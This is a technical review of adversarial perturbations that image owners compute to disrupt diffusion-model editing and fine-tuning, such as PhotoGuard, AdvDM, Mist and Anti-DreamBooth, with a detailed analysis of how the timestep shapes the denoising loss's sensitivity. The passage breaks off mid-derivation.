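# Adversarial perturbations against diffusion models and the role of the timestep

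## Diffusion models, timesteps and adversarial perturbations

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen all work this way. Anyone with access to such a model can also give it an existing photograph, to edit it or to teach the model a face or a drawing style, which the photograph's owner may not want. Since 2023, researchers have been working on preventing this with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice but make the model fail on the image.

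A diffusion model handles images at many levels of noise, and the timestep, t, is the number that specifies the level. An adversarial perturbation can do a lot of damage at some levels and very little at others. Researchers disagree about which levels these are, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how noise is added to an image and removed.

### Adding noise and removing it

Most later work uses the formulation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Adding noise is a fixed recipe with nothing to learn. Take a clean image z_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

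z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The quantity ᾱ_t comes from a noise schedule. Step s adds noise with a small variance β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) from s = 1 to s = t. Each factor is slightly below one, so the product shrinks as t grows, from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last, T, which Ho and colleagues set to 1,000. When ᾱ_t equals 0.25, the noisy image is half the clean image plus 0.87 times the noise. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep without computing the earlier ones, which reduces the computation needed for both training and attacks.

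An image perturbation that shifts z_0 by Δ shifts z_t by √ᾱ_t · Δ, so half of the shift remains at ᾱ_t = 0.25 and almost none remains near T. The size of the shift alone doesn't determine where the model is most sensitive, because the network could react strongly to a small shift at one noise level and barely react to a larger one at another.

Sampling, the generation of a picture, runs the other way. It begins with pure noise z_T and repeats one update for t = T, T − 1, and so on down to 1:

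z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( z_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t) ) + σ_t · n

Here α_t is 1 − β_t, n is fresh noise of size σ_t (left out at the last step), and ε_θ is the denoiser, a neural network that predicts the noise in z_t. The same network handles every timestep and takes t as an input. Each output becomes the next input, so an error at one step carries into all later steps. Practical samplers skip most of the timesteps. For example, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, generated their images in 100 steps.

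The words "early" and "late" are ambiguous because adding noise starts at t = 0 and removing it starts at t = T. In *DiffusionGuard*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) use "early" for the first denoising steps, where t is close to T. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) write that the training loss of Ho and colleagues undersamples the "initial denoising steps". That loss gives less weight to small t, so they must mean the steps near t = 0. The index t is unambiguous, since a larger t always means more noise. Sampling runs from large t to small t, and in an ordinary text-to-image model the coarse outline of the picture forms at large t and the fine detail at small t.

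### The denoising loss

To train the denoiser, Ho and colleagues pick an image, draw a timestep, draw some noise, mix them with the formula above, and compare the network's prediction with the noise that actually went in. The denoising loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = E ‖ ε − ε_θ( √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t ) ‖²

The average E runs over images, over noise draws, and over t, with every timestep from 1 to T equally likely.

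This equal treatment was an engineering choice. Ho and colleagues first derived a loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, which weights each timestep by β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t)). They then dropped the weights. This gives small t less influence than it has in the bound, so training focuses more on the harder task of denoising very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the change improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17. This result shows that uniform weighting produces good images, but not that all timesteps carry equal information about the image.

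The choice to draw t uniformly matters beyond the original training. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu et al., 2025) points out that later fine-tuning and the usual attack use the same expected loss, also with t drawn uniformly. The three differ only in the data and in what the optimiser may adjust: the network's weights in training, a text embedding in fine-tuning, and the image's pixels in the attack.

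### Latent diffusion and text

Running the sampling loop on full-size pixels is slow, so Rombach and colleagues moved it into a compressed space. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that most researchers in this field attack, uses this design. An encoder 𝓔 maps the image x to a smaller array, the latent z_0 = 𝓔(x). With a reduction factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. The denoiser works only on latents, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. The noising formula and the loss stay the same, with z_0 now standing for the latent.

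The text prompt y enters by a separate route. A text encoder τ turns it into a set of vectors, and layers inside the denoiser combine these with the image by cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the noisy latent, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is a scaling constant. This lets each region of the latent draw information from the words that match it best. The prediction becomes ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)), and the text influences it at every timestep.

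The important difference for computing a perturbation is that the encoder runs once per image and has no timestep, while the denoiser runs repeatedly at different values of t. A change to the pixels reaches the denoiser only through the encoder.

### Fine-tuning, editing and inpainting

Fine-tuning is further training on a few images, so that a model can reproduce a particular person, object or style. In the best-known method, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, took three to five photographs of a subject and labelled each with a prompt such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string with little prior meaning. They then updated all layers of the model. Training on so few pictures tends to make the model forget what other dogs look like, so they added a second term that rehearses the general class on pictures the model itself generated beforehand. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023),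 in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write the combined loss, for a denoiser that predicts noise, as the average of

‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ‖² + λ · ‖ ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, c_class) ‖²

where c is the prompt with the rare string, c_class is the generic prompt ("a photo of a dog"), the primed symbols belong to the generated pictures, and λ sets the weight of the rehearsal. Ruiz and colleagues needed about 1,000 iterations, or five minutes on one data-centre GPU for Stable Diffusion.

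Textual inversion changes far less, because it trains only the embedding of one new word. In *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), Gal, Alaluf and colleagues added an invented word to the vocabulary and kept the denoiser and the text encoder frozen. They then optimised the word's embedding vector v to minimise the same denoising loss on three to five images, under prompts like "A photo of" followed by the new word. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) gives the size of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 embedding as about 30 KB, against more than 5 GB for a DreamBooth model. Textual inversion also produces a weaker likeness. In the user study of Ruiz and colleagues, people preferred DreamBooth for fidelity to the subject 68% of the time and textual inversion 22%.

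Textual inversion keeps the network fixed and learns only one vector, so poisoned training images can do harm only by pushing that vector in a wrong direction. DreamBooth changes the network as it trains on the perturbed images, so the images' owner has to disrupt a model that doesn't exist yet when the images go online.

Image-to-image editing needs no training. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, add noise to the source image up to an intermediate time t_0 and then run the sampling loop from there, instead of from pure noise. They count time from 0 to 1. A larger t_0 gives a more realistic result that resembles the source less, and values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for them. On a scale of 1,000 timesteps that is very roughly t = 300 to 600. The sampler never runs the timesteps above t_0, so a perturbation that works only up there has nothing to act on. (Their guides in that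 experiment were rough colour strokes; someone editing a photograph may pick a different starting point.)

In inpainting, the user marks a region of an image to keep, often a face, and the model fills in the rest to match a prompt. Choi and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's face placed in a scene of an arrest. Developers make an inpainting model by fine-tuning an ordinary diffusion model to accept the mask M and the masked source image as inputs alongside the noisy latent. This changes the role of the timestep, because the source image now reaches the denoiser without added noise at every step. Even at t = T, where the latent is pure noise, the perturbation enters at full strength through the masked image. The perturbation must lie inside the kept region, because the model receives only (x + δ) ⊙ M, the perturbed image with everything outside that region blanked out.

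### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Adversarial examples come from research on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines them through a set of allowed perturbations. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ in this set that makes the model's loss on the altered image x + δ as large as possible. The usual set limits the change to each pixel value to at most η, the perturbation budget, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η. With η = 8/255, each colour value can change by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

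The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of perturbed photographs with edits of the originals. The FID between the two sets was 82.57 for random noise, and 130.6 and 167.6 for their two optimised perturbations of the same strength. The absolute values are rough because 60 images are few for FID, but a second measure of similarity between the edits fell in the same order (0.75, 0.58, 0.50).

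Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such a direction. Starting from the original image, it repeats

x_k = Π( x_{k−1} + a · sign(∇_x L(x_{k−1})) )

The gradient ∇_x L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The method moves every value by a fixed step a in that direction, and the projection Π returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. The index k counts PGD iterations and is unrelated to diffusion timesteps, although Mądry and colleagues write it as t.

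Take one pixel value of 120, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. The permitted range is 112 to 128. Suppose four updates have carried the value up to 128 and the gradient is still positive. The fifth step gives 128 + 2 = 130, outside the range, and the projection puts it back to 128. Had the gradient turned negative, the step would have given 126 and the projection would have changed nothing. To minimise a loss instead, one subtracts the step. (Choi and colleagues maximise their objective but print the update with a minus sign, which looks like a slip.)

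Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. When an attack on a diffusion model uses a single timestep per iteration, a timestep with weak gradients therefore changes the image as much as one with strong gradients. But if the attack adds up the gradients of several timesteps before taking the sign, the strong ones dominate.

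Mądry and colleagues tested how good PGD's perturbations are by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were very similar every time, and they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. But they tested classifiers, where the loss for a given image is fixed. The denoising loss depends on a random t and a random ε, so the loss that PGD maximizes on a diffusion model changes with each draw. Le and colleagues accept this and compute their loss at one randomly chosen timestep per iteration, because they consider it infeasible to compute a gradient through the entire sampling process.

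Budgets vary from paper to paper. Salman and colleagues used 16/255 with a step of 2/255 and 200 iterations, and Choi and colleagues also allowed 16/255. Le and colleagues used 0.05, which is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 but only about 6/255 if they run from −1 to 1, as they often do inside diffusion models. Budget size has a large effect. Le and colleagues fine-tuned DreamBooth models on perturbed portraits and counted how often a detector found no face in the generated pictures. The rate was 7% without protection, 8% at a budget of 0.01, 44% at 0.03, 63% at 0.05 and 80% at 0.15, where the perturbation is far easier to see. Two studies that report different sensitive timesteps under different budgets may therefore not conflict.

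### Owner and adversary

In work on diffusion models, the image's owner usually attacks the model by perturbing the image before putting it online. The adversary is the person who later downloads the image to edit it or fine-tune a model on it. In classifier research, by contrast, the adversary is the person who computes the perturbation. *High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth* (2024) describes a typical case, in which someone collects a user's uploaded pictures, personalises a model with them, and generates images of the user committing a crime.

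The terminology therefore differs between papers. Le et al. and Choi et al. call the owner's perturbation a defence. Styborski et al. call it a poison, and use "defence" for whatever the person training the model does to neutralise it. "Owner" and "adversary" are safer terms, though an adversary in this sense may have innocent reasons for wanting a model to train properly.

The owner keeps the original image x private and publishes only x + δ. Le and colleagues sort the possible settings by difficulty. In the convenient setting, the owner knows which model the adversary will fine-tune and with what prompt. This is plausible because few good models were open at the time and many people use the default prompt. In the adverse settings, the owner doesn't know at least one of these and has to use a substitute. In the uncontrolled setting, the adversary also has some clean photographs, and protection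 falls quickly as their share of the training images grows. With four perturbed training images, 63% of the outputs had no detectable face. This fell to 29% with two perturbed and two clean images, and to 8% with one perturbed and three clean, about the same as with no protection.

For inpainting, Choi and colleagues let the adversary choose both the prompt and the mask. They assume only that the picture's owner and the adversary agree on which part of the picture is sensitive, so an owner who protects the face can expect a mask somewhere around it. This assumption seems reasonable for portraits but less so for crowded scenes.

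The adversary has the advantage of acting after the owner has published the perturbed image, and can crop or compress it or wait for a newer model. Salman and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees their perturbations will work on future models. Closed commercial editors are even harder to protect against because the owner cannot compute gradients through them, and in June 2026 *MIRAGE* still described protection against such editors as a gap in earlier work. The adversary can also choose which values of t to train on when fine-tuning a model, or the t_0 at which to begin when editing an image. The owner has to decide which timesteps to attack before knowing either choice.

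## What a perturbation attacks: encoder, denoiser or conditioning

An owner who attacks the encoder doesn't have to choose a timestep t. Any attack that runs the denoiser has to set t, either by drawing it at random or by following the sampler from step to step. Researchers proposed most of these objectives in 2023, and later work has mainly reduced the compute they need or aimed them at a different part of the network.

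### The encoder

Salman and colleagues published two attacks under the name PhotoGuard. The simpler one makes the photograph's latent resemble the latent of some unrelated picture, such as a plain grey image:

minimise ‖ 𝓔(x + δ) − z_target ‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η

They encode the grey image once to obtain z_target. Each PGD iteration then encodes the current version of the photograph, computes its squared distance from z_target, and moves every pixel value one step in the direction that reduces the distance. (As printed, the algorithm subtracts the accumulated perturbation from an image that already contains the earlier perturbations, which would exceed the perturbation budget. They presumably subtract it from the original image.) Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass through the encoder and does not run the denoiser.

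The denoiser then starts from a bad latent, whatever timestep the edit begins at, but it still has the prompt. Salman and colleagues edited a photograph of two men with the prompt "Two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the result had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits. To make sure such flaws came from the perturbation rather than an unlucky draw of noise, the researchers first searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original photograph, then reused it on the perturbed one.

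*Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) says that Glaze, a tool artists use against imitation of their style, also attacks the encoder, although Glaze's code isn't public. EditShield needs no target picture. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), it maximises the distance between the latents of the original and the perturbed image.

### The denoising loss

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to stop people from copying painters' styles with textual inversion. Their method, AdvDM, begins with a definition: an adversarial example for a diffusion model is a slightly altered image to which the model assigns as little probability as possible. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so they maximise the training loss instead:

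maximise E ‖ ε − ε_θ( √ᾱ_t · 𝓔(x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t ) ‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η

Raising the loss does not guarantee that an image becomes less probable under the model, because the loss comes from an upper bound on the image's negative log-probability. Training lowers this bound, which keeps the negative log-probability low, but an attack that raises it may only loosen the bound and leave the image as probable as before. The case for AdvDM therefore depends on its experiments, in which Liang and colleagues measured how badly the model generated pictures from perturbed images by textual inversion, style transfer and image-to-image editing.

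In each iteration, the algorithm encodes the current image, draws one timestep uniformly from 1 to T and one sample of noise, mixes the noise into the encoded image to get z_t, and runs the denoiser once. It then backpropagates the squared error through the denoiser and the encoder to the pixels, and moves each pixel value by 1/255. Liang and colleagues used 40 iterations. With T = 1,000, that is about four draws per hundred timesteps, so a single perturbation uses only a small sample of the noise levels, and a second run on the same painting would use different ones.

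Mist combines this objective with an encoder attack. Xue and Chen write its loss as

L = ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t) ‖² − λ · ‖ 𝓔(x + δ) − 𝓔(y) ‖²

which PGD maximises. The target y is a repeating pattern, which turned out to strengthen the attack. A successor, Mist-v2, pulls the denoiser's prediction itself towards the latent of such a pattern, and Xue and Chen describe it as especially effective at small budgets.

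### Score distillation, and lowering the loss

The backward pass through the denoiser is the expensive part of AdvDM. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found a way to leave it out. By the chain rule, the gradient of the denoising loss at one timestep is

∇_x L = 2 · √ᾱ_t · (∂𝓔/∂x)ᵀ · (∂ε_θ/∂z_t)ᵀ · ( ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε )

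From right to left, this is the denoiser's prediction error, multiplied by the derivative of the denoiser, the derivative of the encoder, and the factor 2 · √ᾱ_t. Score distillation, a technique from text-to-3D generation, drops the derivative of the denoiser and puts in a weight λ(t):

g = λ(t) · √ᾱ_t · (∂𝓔/∂x)ᵀ · ( ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε )

The denoiser now runs only forwards, to compute the error, and the gradient reaches the pixels only through the encoder. If an iteration uses one timestep and PGD takes only the sign of g, λ(t) and √ᾱ_t don't change the update, because both are positive. The timestep still matters because the error depends on it.

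Xue, Liang and colleagues also reversed the direction of the attack and found that gradient descent on the denoising loss, which makes the image easier for the model to denoise, protects images well too. This is surprising if one thinks of an adversarial example as a high-loss input. A plausible explanation is that the perturbation moves the latent towards something simpler than the photograph, so an edit starting from this latent loses the photograph's content.

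Xue and Chen later tested both maximising and minimising the loss on the same 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits, with a budget of 16/255, and edited the results with SDEdit. Edits of unprotected images had an FID of 166. Maximising the loss raised the FID to 297 with the full gradient and 299 with score distillation, while minimising the loss raised it only to 221 and 231, respectively. Xue and Chen still call minimising the more effective variant, so they must be basing that judgement on something other than this FID.

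### A model that the adversary has yet to train

AdvDM computes its gradients on the released model, which DreamBooth then changes. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, write the owner's real problem as

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η of min over θ of E L(x + δ; θ)

where L is the denoising loss. The inner minimum is the adversary's fine-tuning, and the outer maximum is the owner's perturbation. Solving this literally would mean a complete fine-tuning run for every PGD step. At about 1,000 training iterations per run, 200 PGD steps would take 200,000 training iterations for one set of photographs.

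Anti-DreamBooth, the method of Le and colleagues, approximates the answer by alternating between training and attack. The owner keeps a surrogate, which is a stand-in for the model that the adversary will train. Each round has three stages:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for a few iterations on clean photographs of the same person.
2. Run a few PGD steps on the photographs that need protection, maximising the copy's denoising loss at randomly drawn timesteps.
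3. Train the surrogate itself for a few iterations on the photographs as perturbed so far.

Over many rounds the surrogate passes through states that resemble those of a model learning from poisoned pictures, and the perturbation adapts to each state. The owner has to train a diffusion model and needs extra clean photographs. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues perturbed four photographs per person and supplied four others as the clean set. A later variant, SimAC, keeps the scheme but selects the timesteps instead of drawing them uniformly.

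Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, object that Mist and Anti-DreamBooth both optimise against snapshots of the model's weights. Mist uses only the weights before fine-tuning. Anti-DreamBooth uses many intermediate weights, but each update is based only on the current ones and not on the training that follows, so the effect fades as the adversary continues. They make this criticism in pursuit of a harder goal than ruining the output, which is to make the fine-tuned model produce a different, chosen person. Le and colleagues had tried this by minimising the loss towards a target, and conceded that it worked poorly.

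Lee and colleagues match the training process itself. They fine-tune a model on pictures of the target person and save its weights W_target at every iteration. They then take the weights saved at iteration i, train for k iterations on the perturbed photographs to get W_protected, and adjust the perturbation to minimise

‖ W_protected(i + k) − W_target(i + k) ‖² / ‖ W_target(i + k) − W_target(i) ‖²

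The denominator is the distance the target run covered in those k iterations, which keeps the loss on the same scale throughout training. The formula contains no timestep, but the denoising loss in each training iteration depends on one. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure 2,000 times for a set of twelve 256 × 256 images. They fit it on a 24 GB graphics card by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

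### The whole sampling chain

PhotoGuard's other attack deals with the wedding suits. Salman and colleagues treat the entire editing process as one function f, from the photograph and prompt to the finished picture, and push its output towards a target such as a grey image:

minimise ‖ f(x + δ) − x_target ‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η

Each PGD iteration runs the sampler to the end, compares the final picture with the target, and backpropagates through every denoiser call. Because the loss includes the effect of the prompt, the perturbation can suppress that effect too. In the example of the two men, no wedding suits appeared. Across the test edits, the similarity between picture and prompt fell, and the results differed more from edits of the unperturbed photographs than they did after the encoder attack.

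The backward pass has to keep intermediate results for every call to the denoiser, so memory grows with the number of steps. A 40 GB A100 graphics card could not hold them all, so Salman and colleagues took the gradient through only a few of the steps. The sampler's schedule sets the timesteps here, rather than a random draw of t, but shortening the chain to save memory also selects which timesteps the gradient passes through. In *VOID* (2026), an adversary who fine-tunes a whole editing pipeline through 15 denoising steps, starting from t = 600, needs about 79 GB. An owner computing a perturbation would need less, since the weights stay fixed.

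*MIRAGE* attributes the later focus on latent models to this computational load, because the owner can attack a latent model's encoder without computing through the rest of the pipeline. The extra computation may not make the attack much more effective, either. Xue and Chen call the end-to-end attack the strongest on latent models in their main text, but write in their appendix that it has no dominant advantage over the alternatives.

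### Conditioning

In an inpainting model, the masked photograph is the third argument of the denoiser's prediction:

ε_θ( z_t, t, 𝓔((x + δ) ⊙ M), M, τ(y) )

DiffusionGuard exploits this noise-free input by attacking the first denoising steps. The photograph also passes through the encoder, so an encoder attack disrupts inpainting too.

The owner also has to decide which output of the denoiser to disturb. Most attacks use the predicted noise. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) makes the case for the features inside the network, on the grounds that an attack on the final output alone misses weaknesses in earlier layers. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again. *Anti-Inpainting* collects features from the shrinking, middle and enlarging blocks into one vector φ. Its attack runs the original photograph with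 several different latents z and averages the resulting features, which gives a reference that doesn't depend on a single draw of noise. In outline, the objective is

maximise the distance between φ(z, 𝓔(x + δ), M) and the average of φ(z, 𝓔(x), M)

at the cost of a pass through the denoiser for each latent.

Small changes to the prompt can also mislead a model. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) mentions an attack that appends meaningless characters to the prompt so that the text encoder produces the wrong vectors. Like an attack on the image encoder, an attack on the text encoder alone needs no timestep. However, PGD doesn't carry over directly because characters can't change by a fraction. Someone who wants to protect a photograph has little use for such attacks, because the adversary writes the prompt.

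### How much of the fragility belongs to the denoiser

A perturbation reaches the denoiser of a latent model only through the encoder, so it is unclear from a ruined picture which of the two failed. To address this, Zhang and colleagues attacked one module at a time, maximising the distance between its features for the original and the perturbed image.

Xue and Chen removed the encoder altogether. They attacked pixel-space diffusion models, which add and remove noise on the image itself, and compared them with latent models. In each case they used PGD to maximise the denoising loss at random timesteps, edited the perturbed images with SDEdit, and measured the quality of the edits. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. The pixel models were Guided Diffusion and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF. The FID of the edits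 was:

| Model | Space | No perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

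A perturbation budget of 4/255 damaged Stable Diffusion far more than 16/255 damaged any pixel model. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack and Mist-v2's targeted attack on pixel models. Both attacks failed, though the paper shows only example images for them, not measurements.

They attribute this to the encoder amplifying the perturbation. The budget limits the change to the pixels but not to the latent, and Xue, Liang and colleagues had measured latent changes up to ten times as large as the pixel changes that caused them. In a pixel model, the perturbation stays within its budget and mixes with much stronger Gaussian noise, which the denoiser has learned to handle.

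The six models differ in more than the encoder, so some of these comparisons are better than others. Stage II of DeepFloyd IF takes a 64 × 64 version of the picture as an additional input, and Xue and Chen kept that input clean during the attack, so its row is weak evidence. The best comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, since both were trained on ImageNet and work at 256 × 256. The FID of DiT rose by 89 and that of Guided Diffusion by 1. Structural similarity to the original image, however, fell by nearly the same amount for both, 0.11 for DiT and 0.09 for Guided Diffusion, possibly because some of the perturbation survives in the edited picture. These attacks do affect pixel models, but the edits still look like normal pictures.

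Yang and colleagues tested the same idea by keeping the latent model but bypassing its encoder. They ran an Anti-DreamBooth attack directly on the latents, then fine-tuned the model on the altered latents. The decoded latents showed some unexpected changes of style, which the fine-tuned model reproduced faithfully while adding little further damage. Without the encoder's gradients, then, the attack lost most of its effect. The experiment was small and judged by eye, and a perturbation budget for latents isn't directly comparable with one for pixels, but the result agrees with the table.

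The comparison on 400 images supports the same conclusion. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which never runs the denoiser, raised the FID from 166 to 375. Mist reached 372 and Mist-v2 370, while AdvDM, which uses only the denoising loss, reached 297. Score distillation matched AdvDM without differentiating the denoiser, which suggests that the denoiser's gradient adds little. But the test put AdvDM at a disadvantage, because Xue and Chen ran SDEdit at a strength of 0.3, so the edits began near t = 300. AdvDM draws t uniformly up to 1,000, so about 70% of its iterations went to timesteps that the edits never used. An AdvDM restricted to t below 300 might have come closer to the encoder attack's FID.

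Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, replied directly to Xue and Chen. At randomly drawn timesteps, their attack, AtkPDM, adds the same noise to the original and perturbed images and pushes apart their features in the middle of the U-Net, rather than targeting the denoising loss. It makes its changes in the latent space of an autoencoder unrelated to the attacked model, then decodes the result into an image. The attack disrupted SDEdit on pixel models. They tested it on three models, trained on churches, cats and faces, with 30 images for each.

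Their result and the table can both be right. AtkPDM limits the image's overall change as measured by a classifier network, but not the change to each pixel, so it can make changes that a budget of 16/255 would forbid. In their poster for the paper, Shih and colleagues write that pixel models resist pixel-level attacks but remain open to perceptual ones. A measurement by Yang and colleagues helps to explain why the choice of objective matters. Maximising a pixel model's denoising loss barely changed the features in the downsampling and middle blocks of the U-Net. The deviation peaked in the upsampling blocks and fell before the output. AtkPDM instead targets the middle features. Xue and Chen therefore showed that denoisers withstand one family of attacks under a strict budget, but their broader claim that diffusion models are robust goes too far. On latent models, Shih and colleagues report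 performance comparable to existing methods, so feature attacks offer no clear gain where there is an encoder to exploit.

Even when the encoder is fragile, a perturbation may barely affect the output. Yang and colleagues also tested perturbed images on MasaCtrl, a training-free editing method for Stable Diffusion. The loss-based attack had almost no effect beyond slight background noise in some pictures. Fine-tuning on similar perturbed images does much more harm, because the model's weights adapt to the perturbation.

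Two perturbations of the same photograph, computed at different timesteps on Stable Diffusion, both get most of their strength from the encoder. The timestep affects which direction they push the latent, and whether that direction matters at the noise levels where the adversary edits the photograph or trains on it. The choice of timestep can therefore explain why one attack on the denoiser beats another, but probably not why Stable Diffusion is so much easier to attack than a pixel model.

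## How the denoising loss responds to a perturbation at each timestep

Researchers who call a timestep "sensitive" may mean any of four things, and the same timestep can rank high by one meaning and low by another.

The image gradient is the derivative of the denoising loss at timestep t with respect to the pixels. It estimates how much a tiny change to the image would change the loss, and PGD computes it at every iteration. The loss rise is the denoising loss on the finished perturbed image minus the loss on the original at the same t. The effect on learning is the change in what a text embedding or network learns when fine-tuned on perturbed images. The effect on the output is the visible damage to an edited or generated picture.

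Attacks that lower the denoising loss can also spoil edits and harm fine-tuning, so a rise in loss is not a reliable measure of the harm a perturbation does. Styborski and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion 1.5 ten unusual objects by textual inversion, then compared the generated pictures with the real photographs using DINOv2, a network whose features measure how alike two pictures are. The similarity was 0.44 for clean training images, 0.10 for images perturbed by AdvDM, and 0.29 for images perturbed by a version of AdvDM that lowers the loss.

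A perturbation can also affect the loss most at one end of the timestep range and the output most at the other. *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (2024) attacks the first sampling steps, where t is large, because damage there changes the layout of the picture, but most perturbations barely change the denoising loss at those timesteps.

### The gradient at one timestep

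In ordinary fine-tuning and image-to-image editing, the image gradient combines the encoder's derivative, which doesn't depend on t, with three factors that do: √ᾱ_t, the denoiser's derivative J with respect to z_t, and the prediction error r = ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε.

In Stable Diffusion, √ᾱ_t is about 0.95 at t = 100, 0.53 at t = 500 and 0.19 at t = 800. This fivefold drop is too small to explain gradients close to zero at large t.

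The prediction error r also shrinks as t increases. Near t = T the noisy latent is almost pure noise, so the denoiser can return its input and be nearly right. Near t = 0 the latent contains almost no trace of the noise, so the safest prediction is zero and the error is about as large as the noise itself.

The remaining factor, J, describes how strongly the prediction reacts to a change in the input. A rearrangement of the noising formula gives a useful estimate. Suppose the perturbation shifts the latent by Δ. Then

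√ᾱ_t · (z_0 + Δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (ε + c_t · Δ)

with c_t = √( ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) )

The perturbed latent with noise ε is the same array of numbers as the original latent with slightly different noise, and the denoiser receives only that array. If it treats the perturbation Δ as noise, its prediction shifts by c_t · Δ.

Stable Diffusion's schedule has 1,000 steps, and the square root of β rises linearly from √0.00085 to √0.012. Multiplying the factors (1 − β) up to each step gives ᾱ_t = 0.895, 0.278 and 0.037 at t = 100, 500 and 800, so c_t is 2.93, 0.62 and 0.20. A perturbation that changes one latent value by 0.1 therefore changes the predicted noise by about 0.29 at t = 100, 0.06 at t = 500 and 0.02 at t = 800.

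The effect on the loss is more lopsided, because the loss squares the error:

‖ r + c_t Δ ‖² = ‖ r ‖² + 2 c_t (r · Δ) + c_t² ‖ Δ ‖²

The factor c_t² in the last term is 8.6 at t = 100 and 0.039 at t = 800, a ratio of about 220. The middle term can have either sign and depends on r, which changes with every draw of noise, so a perturbation can exploit only the part of the error that recurs across draws.

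The denoiser's prediction also implies an estimate of the clean latent, ( z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ ) / √ᾱ_t. If the prediction is ε + c_t · Δ, the perturbation cancels and this estimate is exactly z_0, the latent of the original image. The loss then rises only because the denoiser has removed the perturbation, so the perturbation would not hinder someone editing the image.

Fine-tuning is different because the training target is still ε. The optimiser can lower the loss only by making the model keep Δ as part of the picture, so the model learns the perturbation. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that a loss-based perturbation hardly affected a training-free editing method, while fine-tuning on similar images did much more harm. It can't fully explain the effects on editing, though, because AdvDM does damage SDEdit edits on Stable Diffusion. The denoiser must therefore leave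 a good part of such perturbations in place.

Neither √ᾱ_t nor c_t applies to the noise-free masked photograph that an inpainting model receives.

### Where the estimate fails

As t approaches 0, c_t grows without limit, and at the first timestep of Stable Diffusion it is 34. Real denoisers predict almost no noise at that noise level, whatever the picture, so a slight perturbation of the latent does not cause the large change in predicted noise that c_t implies.

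A derivation by Styborski and colleagues shows what goes wrong. They assume that clean latents follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The latent and the noise are then jointly Gaussian, and the best possible prediction of the noise has a closed form:

E[ε | z_t] = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ( ᾱ_t Σ + (1 − ᾱ_t) I )⁻¹ · ( z_t − √ᾱ_t μ )

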